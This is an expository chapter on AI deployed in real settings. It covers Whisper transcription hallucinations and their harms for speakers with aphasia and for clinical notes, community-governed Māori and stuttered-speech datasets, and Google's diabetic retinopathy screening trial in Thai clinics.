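When someone speaks clearly, the audio largely determines the next word. During a pause, the audio carries little information, so the next word depends mostly on what usually came next in the training text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that the decoder cannot output silence. Its only alternative to writing more text is to end the transcript, and it was trained mostly to write fluent text. Once it has written "thank you for", the word "watching" becomes likely regardless of the audio.

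Many older systems map sound to characters more directly, with a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The software divides the recording into slices of, say, 40 milliseconds and chooses a character or a blank for each one. It then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks:

P(characters | audio) = P(c₁ | audio) × P(c₂ | audio) × P(c₃ | audio) × …

A pause is a run of blanks. No term in the formula depends on earlier characters, so one mistake doesn't make a whole phrase more likely.

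*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on 8,732 short clips of city noise, such as air conditioners and street music. A CTC model produced text for 13.5% of the clips and Whisper for 99.97%. Most of Whisper's outputs were trivial (it transcribed 55% of the clips as "so"), but 8.5% were more than five words or word pieces long.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech and got words or numbers from 40% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching", which the team traces to training on video subtitles. Whisper produced text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips, and cutting the same sound to a different length could change the words.

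Older designs also fail, but usually in a way that a reader can see. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a CTC model and a related type, a transducer, on about 10,000 recordings, most of them with noise, echo or other damage. Among the transcripts that differed most from what the speakers had said, an AI judge found fluent, off-topic text in only 1 of the CTC model's 185 and 8 of the transducer's 116. When the team disabled the last layer of each encoder, the output became repetitive or garbled, as in "yeah qra lack deonateed". A doctor would recognise that as a fault but could mistake an invented sentence in good English for part of the conversation.

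The newest recognisers, which contain large language models, have a similar problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them produced text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise.

### Speakers with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak. People who have it tend to pause for longer, so in *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether Whisper invented more text when transcribing their speech. They used interviews in which 437 Americans, with and without aphasia, retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The team divided the recordings into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long.

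They ran every segment through Whisper twice in April and May 2023, because invented text tended to change between runs while correct text stayed the same. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction to "combine the softened butter" in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The team checked such discrepancies by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. When the team compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. These figures are probably too low, since the method missed any invention that came out the same both times.

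The team judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual remarks or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or linked to a website. In one, the software added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella. The 38% also includes much milder cases, such as transcripts where the software only added thanks to the audience for watching. But even a harmless-looking addition could matter if software scores a job interview from its transcript, and Koenecke and colleagues warn that an employer who used biased transcripts in this way might break American disability law.

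Pauses explain part of the gap. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In a statistical model that held age, education and other traits constant, an increase in the silent share from 15% to 41% went with about 28% higher odds of invented text. But within each group, the silent share differed little between segments with invented text and those without. Among speakers with aphasia, it was 42.4% for segments with invented text and 40.6% for the rest. Segments with more words also had more invented text, so silence was not the only cause.

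In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the team ran the 187 segments again and found invented text in only 12. The earlier counts imply that 125 of the segments had produced invented text in both spring runs, so chance cannot explain a drop this large. Nine of the remaining 12 segments came from people with aphasia.

Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text on the same 187 segments, but the comparison favoured them because the team had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed. A follow-up, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), made a fairer comparison by running a whole collection of 6,185 longer segments through six services in October 2023. The team confirmed 56 inventions, all by Whisper, 53 of which were for speakers with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of the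 segments from speakers with aphasia and 0.2% of the others. The gap remained after the team adjusted for pauses and background noise, so something else about aphasic speech, perhaps its broken-off words, may also lead the decoder to invent text.

### In the consulting room

In October 2024, Associated Press journalists Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool built on Whisper. The tool, made by Nabla, transcribed and summarised conversations between doctors and patients, and had handled an estimated 7 million visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could have serious results, so this looks like deployment bias, although Nabla had first fine-tuned the model on medical language.

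The journalists also spoke to people who used Whisper elsewhere. One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected. This can be consistent with the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper* (which Schellmann co-wrote) because a meeting contains many sentences. A 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, about 72% of consultations would contain some. If the chance were 0.14%, about 12% would. Neither figure is an estimate for Nabla, whose modified model may have been better or worse.

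Nabla told the journalists that it knew about the problem and was working on it. It said that clinicians had to edit and approve each note, though this requirement could change. techyes' *Open ai whisper hospitals transcription hallucinations studies* (2024), apparently a copy of another outlet's report, summarises a fuller reply on the company's blog. Nabla wrote there that the transcript did not go directly into the patient's record. A language model first checked the note against the transcript and what was known about the patient, and accepted only facts with "definitive proof". By then the tool had processed 9 million visits, and the company said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

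The second check can catch a mistake that the software makes while summarising, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake in the transcript. If Whisper inserts "I've been dizzy since Tuesday", the transcript supports the claim that the patient is dizzy, and her history may not contradict it.

Nabla's tool also erased the recording, for what the company called "data safety reasons", so the only remaining check was the doctor's memory. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the journalists, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A doctor would probably notice "hyperactivated antibiotics", a drug that Whisper invented in one of the aphasia interviews, but after a dozen appointments she might accept the dizziness. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the tool was accurate.

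A good reason to erase recordings is that a leak could expose patients' most private conversations. A California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the journalists that she had refused to let her child's clinic share audio with technology companies. As a compromise, a hospital could keep each recording, encrypted, until the clinician has approved the note. It could also ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings longer, to measure how often the tool invents text.

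### Counting inventions separately

Word error rate (WER) is a poor measure of this danger. If a 1,000-word transcript gains the six words "she takes warfarin for her heart", its WER rises by only 0.6 percentage points. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, therefore propose a separate hallucination error rate (HER):

HER = transcripts with invented text / all transcripts

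They calculated both rates for a range of models on up to 1,000 recordings from each of several settings, using a language model to classify the errors. The table compares four models on audiobooks, the usual benchmark, and on mock medical consultations.

| Model | WER, audiobooks | WER, consultations | HER, consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 2.0% | 25.5% | 22.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 2.2% | 19.2% | 4.5% |
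| HuBERT-large | 2.2% | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Whisper-tiny | 7.6% | 32.8% | 16.8% |

A clinic that chose a model by its audiobook benchmark score would see almost no difference between the first three models and might pick Qwen2-Audio, which invented text in consultations at about five times the rate of Whisper-large-v3. Even WER measured on consultations could be misleading, because Whisper-tiny got more words wrong than Qwen2-Audio but invented text less often.

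HuBERT, which maps sound to characters, had a higher HER than the large Whisper model, which complicates the contrast between old and new designs. The AI judge may have counted some badly garbled transcripts as inventions, and it agreed with human reviewers less (0.60) than they agreed with each other (0.71). Still, the result suggests that a clinic should not switch to an older model just because its design makes fluent inventions less likely.

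Evaluators also have to decide what a correct transcript is. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a halting sentence. All six preferred the one without "um", broken-off words or repeated phrases, because it was closest to what they had meant to say. But a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery may need every repetition. The choice affects which product looks best. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper had a lower WER than Amazon's service when the team kept nearly everything, and a higher one when they removed the repetitions.

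### Repairs and their side effects

The simplest fix is to remove silence before the audio reaches the decoder. A voice activity detector is a small program that marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, so that other software can cut the rest. Barański and colleagues added noises of up to 30 seconds before or after short spoken sentences, which raised Whisper's word error rate to 105%, meaning there were more errors than spoken words. A good detector reduced it to 8%. Deleting repeated text and phrases from a list of common inventions, without the detector, reduced it to 17%, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5%.

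The list of phrases to delete has to suit the setting. The team left "thank you" off the list because people really say it, even though Whisper invents it more often than any other phrase. But they suggest that software for doctors could safely delete any phrase beginning with "subtitles by".

Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that a version of the same detector was only 61% accurate on a collection of everyday sounds, so a lot of noise could still reach the decoder. Missing real speech is a worse mistake for people with aphasia. Lin and colleagues warn that software which assumes ordinary pauses may treat someone who stops in the middle of a sentence as having finished. A stroke clinic would need to test its detector on its own patients, because it might prevent invented sentences but leave out things the patients said.

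Another approach is to change the decoder. Each layer of the decoder has 20 "attention heads", components that relate words to one another, and Wang and colleagues found that 3 of them accounted for most of the invented text. They retrained only those heads on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. Whisper then produced text for 15.5% of the city noise clips instead of 99.97%, and its WER on clear speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When they retrained the whole decoder this way, it produced text for almost none of the noise clips, but its WER on speech was 100%, the same as if it had transcribed nothing. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids retraining by adjusting the encoder's internal signals while the model runs. This reduced the share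 of non-speech recordings with invented text from 87% to 27%.

A test that includes only noise would favour a model that never outputs anything. Zolkepli therefore also tested whether models could transcribe the commonly invented phrases when a synthetic voice spoke them. The table compares Whisper, a Malay version whose developers had added noise with empty transcripts to its training data, and Zolkepli's own version, which was trained on both noise and the spoken phrases.

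| | Whisper-large-v3 | Malay version | Noise and spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written during room noise | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Words written for real audio without speech | 99.9% | 8.5% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 41.1% | 82.7% |
| WER, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 10.6% | 4.1% |

The Malay version invented less text partly because it had become less likely to write anything at all. It output nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase, which would be a serious fault for patients who repeat themselves. Zolkepli's version was better at recovering speech but still wrote words for nearly half of the real recordings that contained no speech. Its average error rate across 58 languages was also higher than the original's. The room-noise test had only 42 clips, so the 2.4% represents a single clip. A developer adapting a model for stroke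 patients would want real recordings with long pauses and repetitions, perhaps including stuttered speech, as well as synthetic phrases.

Buyers should also check the software that runs the model. OpenAI's program for running Whisper has safeguards, such as a threshold for the estimated probability that nobody is speaking. Zolkepli found that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, offered none of these settings. A hospital that switched from OpenAI's program to vLLM could therefore lose these safeguards even if it kept the same model.

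Since some inventions will get through, software can flag doubtful passages for a person to check. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) describes a simple classifier that used signals inside Whisper's decoder to predict its hallucinations with 88.1% accuracy on one collection of speech. If 1% of passages contained an invention, and the classifier detected 88.1% of those and wrongly flagged 11.9% of accurate passages, it would flag about 127 of every 1,000 passages, of which only 9 would contain inventions. A doctor would have to judge all 127 from memory unless the recording was kept. With the recording, she could check a 15-minute consultation by replaying about 11 ten-second passages, which would take about two minutes and catch nearly nine in ten inventions.

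## Speech data collected and governed by the people who speak

To accurately transcribe the speech of stroke patients or speakers of a small language, a developer needs recordings that only those people can make. Usually a company collects the recordings and then decides how to label them, what score is good enough and who may use the result. In New Zealand and China, two groups of speakers have made most of these decisions themselves.

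### A radio station's archive

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, has kept recordings of its broadcasts since 1990. Te reo Māori, the Māori language, declined rapidly in the first half of the twentieth century, so recordings of native speakers are valuable to people learning it today. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that by 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, but found that transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive.

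The staff decided to build transcription software. They first recorded elders, whose speech they most wanted to transcribe, but they needed many more voices, so they ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"), in which people read phrases aloud. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases. This produced more than 300 hours of speech with matching text. Mahelona and Jones (2020) report in *Indigenous ASR* that the station used these recordings to build the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori.

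The station holds the recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. It may use them only for the benefit of the Māori people.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data then grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the recogniser's word error rate (WER) on the station's own test fell from 27% to 10%. The team also switched to a newer type of neural network, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

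### An improvement the station rejected

The engineers compare each new version's word error rate (WER) with the old one's. Two or three language specialists then read the transcripts, and the station does not release the new version until they are satisfied.

One version often lost the text when a second person started speaking. The team made a 60-minute test from news bulletins, in which a presenter introduces clips from interviews, and created more training examples by joining recordings of different speakers. The next version mostly fixed the problem and had a lower WER, but the specialists found a new fault. In the station's region, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen) but still spell it with "wh". Earlier versions had handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", two words that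 make no sense together.

The station held the version back. It would have tolerated another new fault, confusion between the small words "ko" and "kua", because the sentences were still grammatical with either word. But Leoni and colleagues considered the "wh" spelling non-negotiable, because the station is accountable to the five tribes of the Far North and that spelling was how their speech was written.

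The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English it had added to the training data, because English speakers normally spell an "h" sound with an "h". The team then added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori from the public campaign and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages. This corrected the spelling and reduced the WER further, though we can't tell which addition helped more. As with the smile detector, the solution was more data of the right kind, but a developer who looked only at the WER would have released the faulty version.

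### Recording people who stutter

About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat a sound, stretch it, or get stuck before a word, which speech therapists call a block. StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese speakers who stutter, was frustrated that speech recognisers worked badly for its members, so it collected its own data. In *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering*, Li and Wu (2024) describe the resulting dataset, which StammerTalk produced with their American non-profit, AImpower.

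Two volunteers who stutter recorded 70 other adults over video calls between January and November 2023. Each session included about half an hour of conversation and half an hour of reading voice commands. The finished collection had about 50 hours of speech from 72 people. Earlier collections contained little conversation, a serious omission because the same person may be fluent when alone and stutter severely on the telephone. Many participants had rarely spoken to another person who stutters, and enjoyed it enough to talk longer. Li and Wu found in a separate study that the project strengthened bonds within the community. The reading half is less natural because the volunteers asked anyone who read too fluently to stutter on purpose or read the list again.

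The volunteers wrote the labelling guidelines with advice from speech therapists and researchers, and two professional annotators who do not stutter applied them. Rong Gong, a StammerTalk leader who stutters, then checked every transcript.

His check was important because outsiders often label stuttering badly. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) discusses Sep-28k, a widely used collection of English podcast clips. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its annotators scored 0.62 for repeated words but only 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for stretched sounds. When two researchers who stutter reviewed 2,621 of the clips, they changed the labels on more than a quarter.

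In Tang and colleagues' workshops, people who stutter used cues such as a change in breathing to tell one kind of stutter from another. The resulting guidelines warn developers against cutting sections without speech out of training recordings. Cutting silence helps stop Whisper from inventing text, but it can also remove silent blocks, which are part of stuttered speech. People who stutter and experienced therapists still often disagreed about the same recording, so lived experience can improve the labels but doesn't always produce a single correct one.

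### What counts as a correct transcript

StammerTalk chose to transcribe every repetition. If a man says "my my my name is Ming", a word-for-word transcript has six words and a cleaned one has four. The choice of reference transcript determines which recogniser scores better.

| Recogniser's output | WER against cleaned transcript | WER against word-for-word transcript |
|---|---|---|
| "My name is Ming" | 0% | 33% |
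| "My my my name is Ming" | 50% | 0% |

Training a model on cleaned transcripts has the same effect as testing it on them. The model learns to delete repetitions because its developer has labelled them as something the user did not want written down.

Li and Wu scored Whisper against both kinds of transcript. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so they used the character error rate, which is calculated like WER but counts characters instead of words.

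| Stuttering | Conversation, cleaned | Conversation, word for word | Commands, cleaned | Commands, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.7% | 12.5% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 13.5% | 17.4% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Severe | 19.5% | 31.3% | 66.5% | 59.3% |

For people with a mild stutter, Whisper's error rate on conversations, measured against cleaned transcripts, is within the 7.7% to 12.8% range of its published results on general Mandarin benchmarks. The choice of transcript matters much more for people with a severe stutter. The deletion rate in their conversations rose from 7.9% with cleaned transcripts to 24.2% with word-for-word ones, because Whisper had left out many of the repetitions.

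With severely stuttered commands, Whisper instead wrote many extra characters, so its output was closer to the word-for-word transcript. A voice assistant needs the clean command, while some speakers want captions that include their stutter, and Whisper tended to produce the wrong kind of transcript for each use. The results for severe stuttering are imprecise because they come from only seven speakers in conversation and four reading commands.

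*Our Collective Voices* (2025) describes fine-tuning recognisers on the collection and concludes that the data can help reduce their bias towards fluent speech. By 2025, recognisers trained on these recordings had reached a character error rate of about 5%. This is far below Whisper's original figures, but the tests may have used different recordings and transcripts, so training may not explain the whole difference.

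*Cripping AI* (2026) reports that many people who stutter want the option of word-for-word captions, which normalize stuttering and acknowledge it as part of who they are. Viewers, however, may prefer captions without repetitions. The people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues consulted preferred the cleanest version but wanted users to have a choice. Some who were earlier in their recovery were interested in a fuller record of their progress.

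In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue that such rules amount to a language policy, even if nobody has written one. They count a guideline that imposes standard spelling over local spelling as a warning sign. But Te Hiku's specialists insisted on writing the standard "wh" even for people who pronounce it "h". One community may want a rule that another experiences as erasure, so an outsider can't pick the respectful convention without asking.

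A company can store a word-for-word transcript and remove repetitions only when a user asks, instead of making one choice for everybody. It can't recover the repetitions from a cleaned transcript. StammerTalk's collection includes both versions. The speaker should control the setting, however, because a word-for-word transcript of a job interview could reveal a disability to everyone who reads it.

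### People who speak through a device

In the position paper *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (September 2026), Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues argue that problems like these come from a division between researchers. Engineers build the models and benchmarks, while researchers who study users describe how the products affect them, and the two groups seldom read or review each other's work. As a result, speech technology relies on incomplete models of communication and identity, and its tests measure the wrong things.

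Their main example is people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), ways of communicating other than speech. A person who cannot speak, or finds it difficult, may type a sentence for a device to say aloud. Engineers have concentrated on making this faster. But conversation also depends on murmurs of agreement and jokes, and a user who can't produce these in time loses some of her ability to express her personality.

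The voice of a communication device is part of its user's identity, but users may have to settle for the closest match on a menu. Developers have adapted a Czech voice to speak Lakota, a Native American language, and some non-binary users have had to adapt voices designed for men or women. Users may also become attached to a voice that never suited them because they have used it for years.

Common tests are poor at judging whether a synthetic voice suits its user. Some compare it with a recording of the user's own voice, but no such recording exists for someone who has never spoken, and some users who can speak don't want to sound like themselves. Others rely on ratings from strangers. Teleki and colleagues propose asking the user, people who know the user, and strangers to judge the voice in realistic situations, such as chatting with a friend or ordering coffee.

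The paper reports no new experiment and describes its proposals as sketches. It acknowledges that a user and her listeners may judge a voice differently, but gives no general rule for handling this. If strangers can't understand the voice she loves, she might reasonably use another one to order coffee. Three panels of listeners would also be impractical for an engineer comparing ten versions in a week. The paper proposes keeping numerical scores and adding evaluations in which the people affected help decide what success means. Te Hiku shows that a small organisation can do this. Its specialists read the transcripts after the engineers calculate the WER.

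### Who may use the recordings

The two projects made different choices about control. Te Hiku's licence reserves the benefits for Māori. AImpower fine-tuned Whisper on the stuttering data and released the resulting model, *StutteredSpeechASR*, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anybody use it, even in a commercial product. The recordings are more restricted. According to the StammerTalk data page, users must accept conditions and share their contact details, and the public version contains 43 hours from 66 speakers instead of the full collection, because participants gave different kinds of consent.

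Openly releasing recordings of stuttered speech could improve speech recognition for people who stutter in many companies' products, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Govern With, Not For*, warn that these recordings can reveal a person's condition without their consent or misrepresent them. In their interviews and surveys, participants in the United States and China wanted organisations to be open about how they use the data, keep communicating, and provide strong privacy and security.

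A restrictive licence reduces those risks, but if large companies can't train on Te Hiku's recordings, Māori speakers may get worse results from the software already on their phones. The licence also can't stop a company from training on Māori speech it finds elsewhere. Still, a community whose language the state spent generations trying to replace could reasonably decide that control matters more than a quicker improvement in somebody else's product.

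### Money, representation and the general models

Fifty hours is far less than the 680,000 on which OpenAI first trained Whisper, but a community can adapt an existing model, as AImpower did with one already trained on Mandarin. Even less data may be enough for a narrow task. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice made from under eight hours of good recordings, with a word error rate of 6.78%. But recognising thousands of different voices is harder than producing one clear one, and Te Hiku needed far more data for its recogniser.

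The work also needed money. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports a New Zealand government investment in the station's wider language project, which also covers New Zealand English and Pacific languages. StammerTalk paid participants 100 yuan each, or 7,000 yuan (about $1,000) in total. This was possible because volunteers gave their time for most of a year and a company annotated the speech for free. Few communities can count on either kind of help. Teleki and colleagues mention one possible source of income, a new feature of the Mozilla Data Collective that lets communities charge for their data.

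These organisations' right to speak for everyone else is also open to question. Te Hiku answers to five tribes in one region, but people throughout New Zealand speak te reo Māori, and their pronunciation varies. StammerTalk recruited through its own account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. It welcomed people who hide their stutter, but those who avoid the subject were probably less likely to see the invitation or accept it. Te Hiku partly addresses the problem by including speakers from different tribes in its data, and StammerTalk by letting participants decide whether to share their recordings publicly. Neither measure settles disagreements over rules that must apply to everyone, such as how to spell a word.

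The strongest competition comes from general models that cover many languages. Whisper supports Māori, and Meta has built a recogniser for more than 1,000 languages. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024), citing *Time* magazine, reported that Te Hiku's software was 92% accurate and had outperformed large technology companies' attempts. Peter-Lucas Jones, the station's chief executive, told the NZ Herald (2024) that Google's and OpenAI's tools lagged because no proficient Māori speakers had helped to make them. These reports give no error rates for the competing products, and general models have improved since. But covering a language does not guarantee quality, as Metzger and colleagues found when they tested Meta's system on English spoken by Nkore speakers.

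A fair comparison would require running the latest general models and Te Hiku's on the same new recordings, with speakers from several regions, and asking language specialists to read the transcripts. A general model might well have the lower word error rate but could still make errors such as writing "haka mua".

The two approaches already overlap. Te Hiku builds its recogniser with software from NVIDIA and trains it partly on English, while AImpower's recogniser is a modified Whisper. If general models become good enough that a community no longer needs to build its own, it will still need a way to decide whether to accept them. Te Hiku's test for changes of speaker used only an hour of audio, so even a group that could never collect 5,000 hours could make one like it.

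## Eye screening in clinics in Thailand

In Thailand, Google tested eye-screening software that was usually right when it gave an answer. Unlike the speech systems, which did harm mainly by giving wrong answers, this software burdened patients and nurses by giving no answer for more than a fifth of the photographs.

The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, but treatment works best early, so health services try to photograph the retinas of everyone with diabetes regularly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those people every year. If the specialists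 had read all the photographs, each would have had to assess 13,500 patients a year.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a neural network trained on more than 128,000 retinal photographs graded by eye doctors (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, 2026). It detected "referable" retinopathy, meaning disease serious enough for a specialist to examine. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists its results at two thresholds. On photographs of 4,997 American patients, sensitivity was 90.3% and specificity was 98.1% at the stricter threshold, compared with 97.5% and 93.4% at the more lenient one. Results on French photographs were similar.

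Google also tested the system on Thai data before the clinics used it. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) ran it on nearly 30,000 stored photographs of about 7,500 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. Sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 96.9% and specificity 95.6%. The programme's trained human graders had a sensitivity of only 74%, according to *In-person verification of deep learning algorithm for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Wongchaisuwat, Trinavarat and colleagues, 2021). These results would have reassured a developer worried about the portability trap, because the patients came from Thailand.

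But these figures cover only photographs that were clear enough to grade, and a nurse still has to decide what to do with a patient whose photograph is too blurred. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt to reproduce the 2016 results, notes that eye doctors had rated the original photographs for quality as well as disease. It also cites an estimate that only 75% of the photographs in a public collection from the same American source were gradable.

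### Nurses at eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the system. Over eight months, researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces to watch eye screenings and interview the nurses (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A separate study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time. All the patients had agreed to take part, under medical supervision.

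The team first recorded how screening worked without the software. A nurse photographed the retina and looked for signs of disease. One nurse said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks, and the reply took another week or two. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually heard back within days. The longest waits were ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review, while the new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

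Nurses hoped to learn from the system, and some hoped its results would support them when doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one told the researchers. The system worked well for some nurses. Beede told MIT Technology Review about one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Nurses could also identify a patient who needed treatment immediately and refer them sooner.

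The trouble came from the photographs that the software rejected without grading, more than a fifth of the total. Under the study's rules, the clinic had to refer those patients to an eye specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, particularly when they saw no disease in the rejected photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. They retook photographs, and some tried editing them until the software accepted them. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, points out that this lengthened visits for staff who already had too many patients.

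### Bright rooms and a strict quality rule

Most cameras of this kind work best in a dark room, where the pupil widens and lets more light reach the retina. Many of the clinics had no suitable room, and nurses took photographs with the ceiling lights on, as the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng noted in *From Proof of Concept to Production*. Some of the photographs were blurred or had dark areas. Reinmund and colleagues include the same problem in their list of mismatches in care work.

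The software rejected photographs whose quality fell below a threshold and graded the rest for disease. A stricter threshold makes the grades more accurate, because the software grades only the clearer photographs, but it leaves more patients without a result.

Referring those patients was normal medical practice. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* explains that clinics do this because about half of patients with ungradable photographs turn out to have significant eye disease. One common cause is a cataract, a clouding of the lens that blocks the camera's view, and *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* recommends referral for that reason. An unreadable photograph is therefore evidence that something may be wrong with the eye when a skilled photographer takes it in a dark room. But in a brightly lit room the lighting alone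 may be the cause, so in the Thai clinics the same rule probably sent more healthy people to the specialist.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom need a specialist. The software is as accurate as in the 2019 Thai test, but it rejects 21% of patients, whether or not they are ill, and the clinic refers all of those patients to a specialist.

| | Photograph graded | Photograph refused | Everyone |
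|---|---|---|---|
| People who need a specialist | 79 | 21 | 100 |
| Of these, referred | 77 | 21 | 98 |
| People who do not | 711 | 189 | 900 |
| Of these, referred | 31 | 189 | 220 |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 100% | 24% |

A report on only the graded photographs would give a false positive rate of 4.4%, but almost a quarter of the people who don't need a specialist would have to travel to one. The rule does catch 21 people who need treatment. Whether that justifies 189 unnecessary trips depends, as in the mole clinic, on how far away the specialist is and how many appointments are available.

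Slow internet connections caused a separate delay, because the software ran on distant servers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. With one photograph per eye, that is two to three minutes a patient, so a clinic sending one picture at a time could screen at most 20 to 30 people an hour. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff got through only ten in the first two hours. Retakes and internet outages would have added to the wait. A more accurate model on the same servers would have had the same upload delay. A model small enough to run inside the clinic could have avoided the upload, but the developers would have had to test the smaller version separately, as with voice software.

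### A failed deployment or a useful pilot

Okolo blames the problems on a poor understanding of how the clinics already worked, and argues that the nurses and patients could have helped prevent them if the developers had involved them earlier. This is plausible for the problems with the lighting and the internet. But, as Okolo acknowledges, the researchers did fieldwork before the system arrived. Beede and colleagues also present the study as a way to find such problems before widespread use, as Selbst and colleagues recommend when they call for pilot studies. Even so, finding the problems this way meant that some patients made unnecessary trips.

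During the study, the team changed the referral rule. When the software rejected a photograph, the clinic no longer referred the patient automatically. Instead, an eye specialist reviewed the photograph together with the patient's medical records. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. Under the new rule, though, these patients had to wait for a specialist's opinion, as they had under the old system.

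Google's researchers then held design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at the sites where they planned to use the system next. They also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and improving the model's handling of poor photographs. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a competing product, told MIT Technology Review that such systems have to fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty instead of rejecting it.

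### The accuracy study in Thailand

The main Thai results appeared two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), which followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system gave its grade and recommendation during the visit, and a regional retinal specialist then checked every photograph as a precaution. A separate panel of specialists decided the correct grades.

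For retinopathy that threatened the patient's vision, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The regional specialists, who were there to catch the system's mistakes, had a similar specificity (95.5%) but found fewer of the serious cases, with a sensitivity of 84.8%.

The study enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, before Beede and colleagues had published their findings, so its results do not show a redesign succeeding after a failed first attempt. It is probably the accuracy study that their fieldwork accompanied. Both results can be true of the same system, because the study measured the accuracy of the system's grades, while the fieldwork examined its use in clinics.

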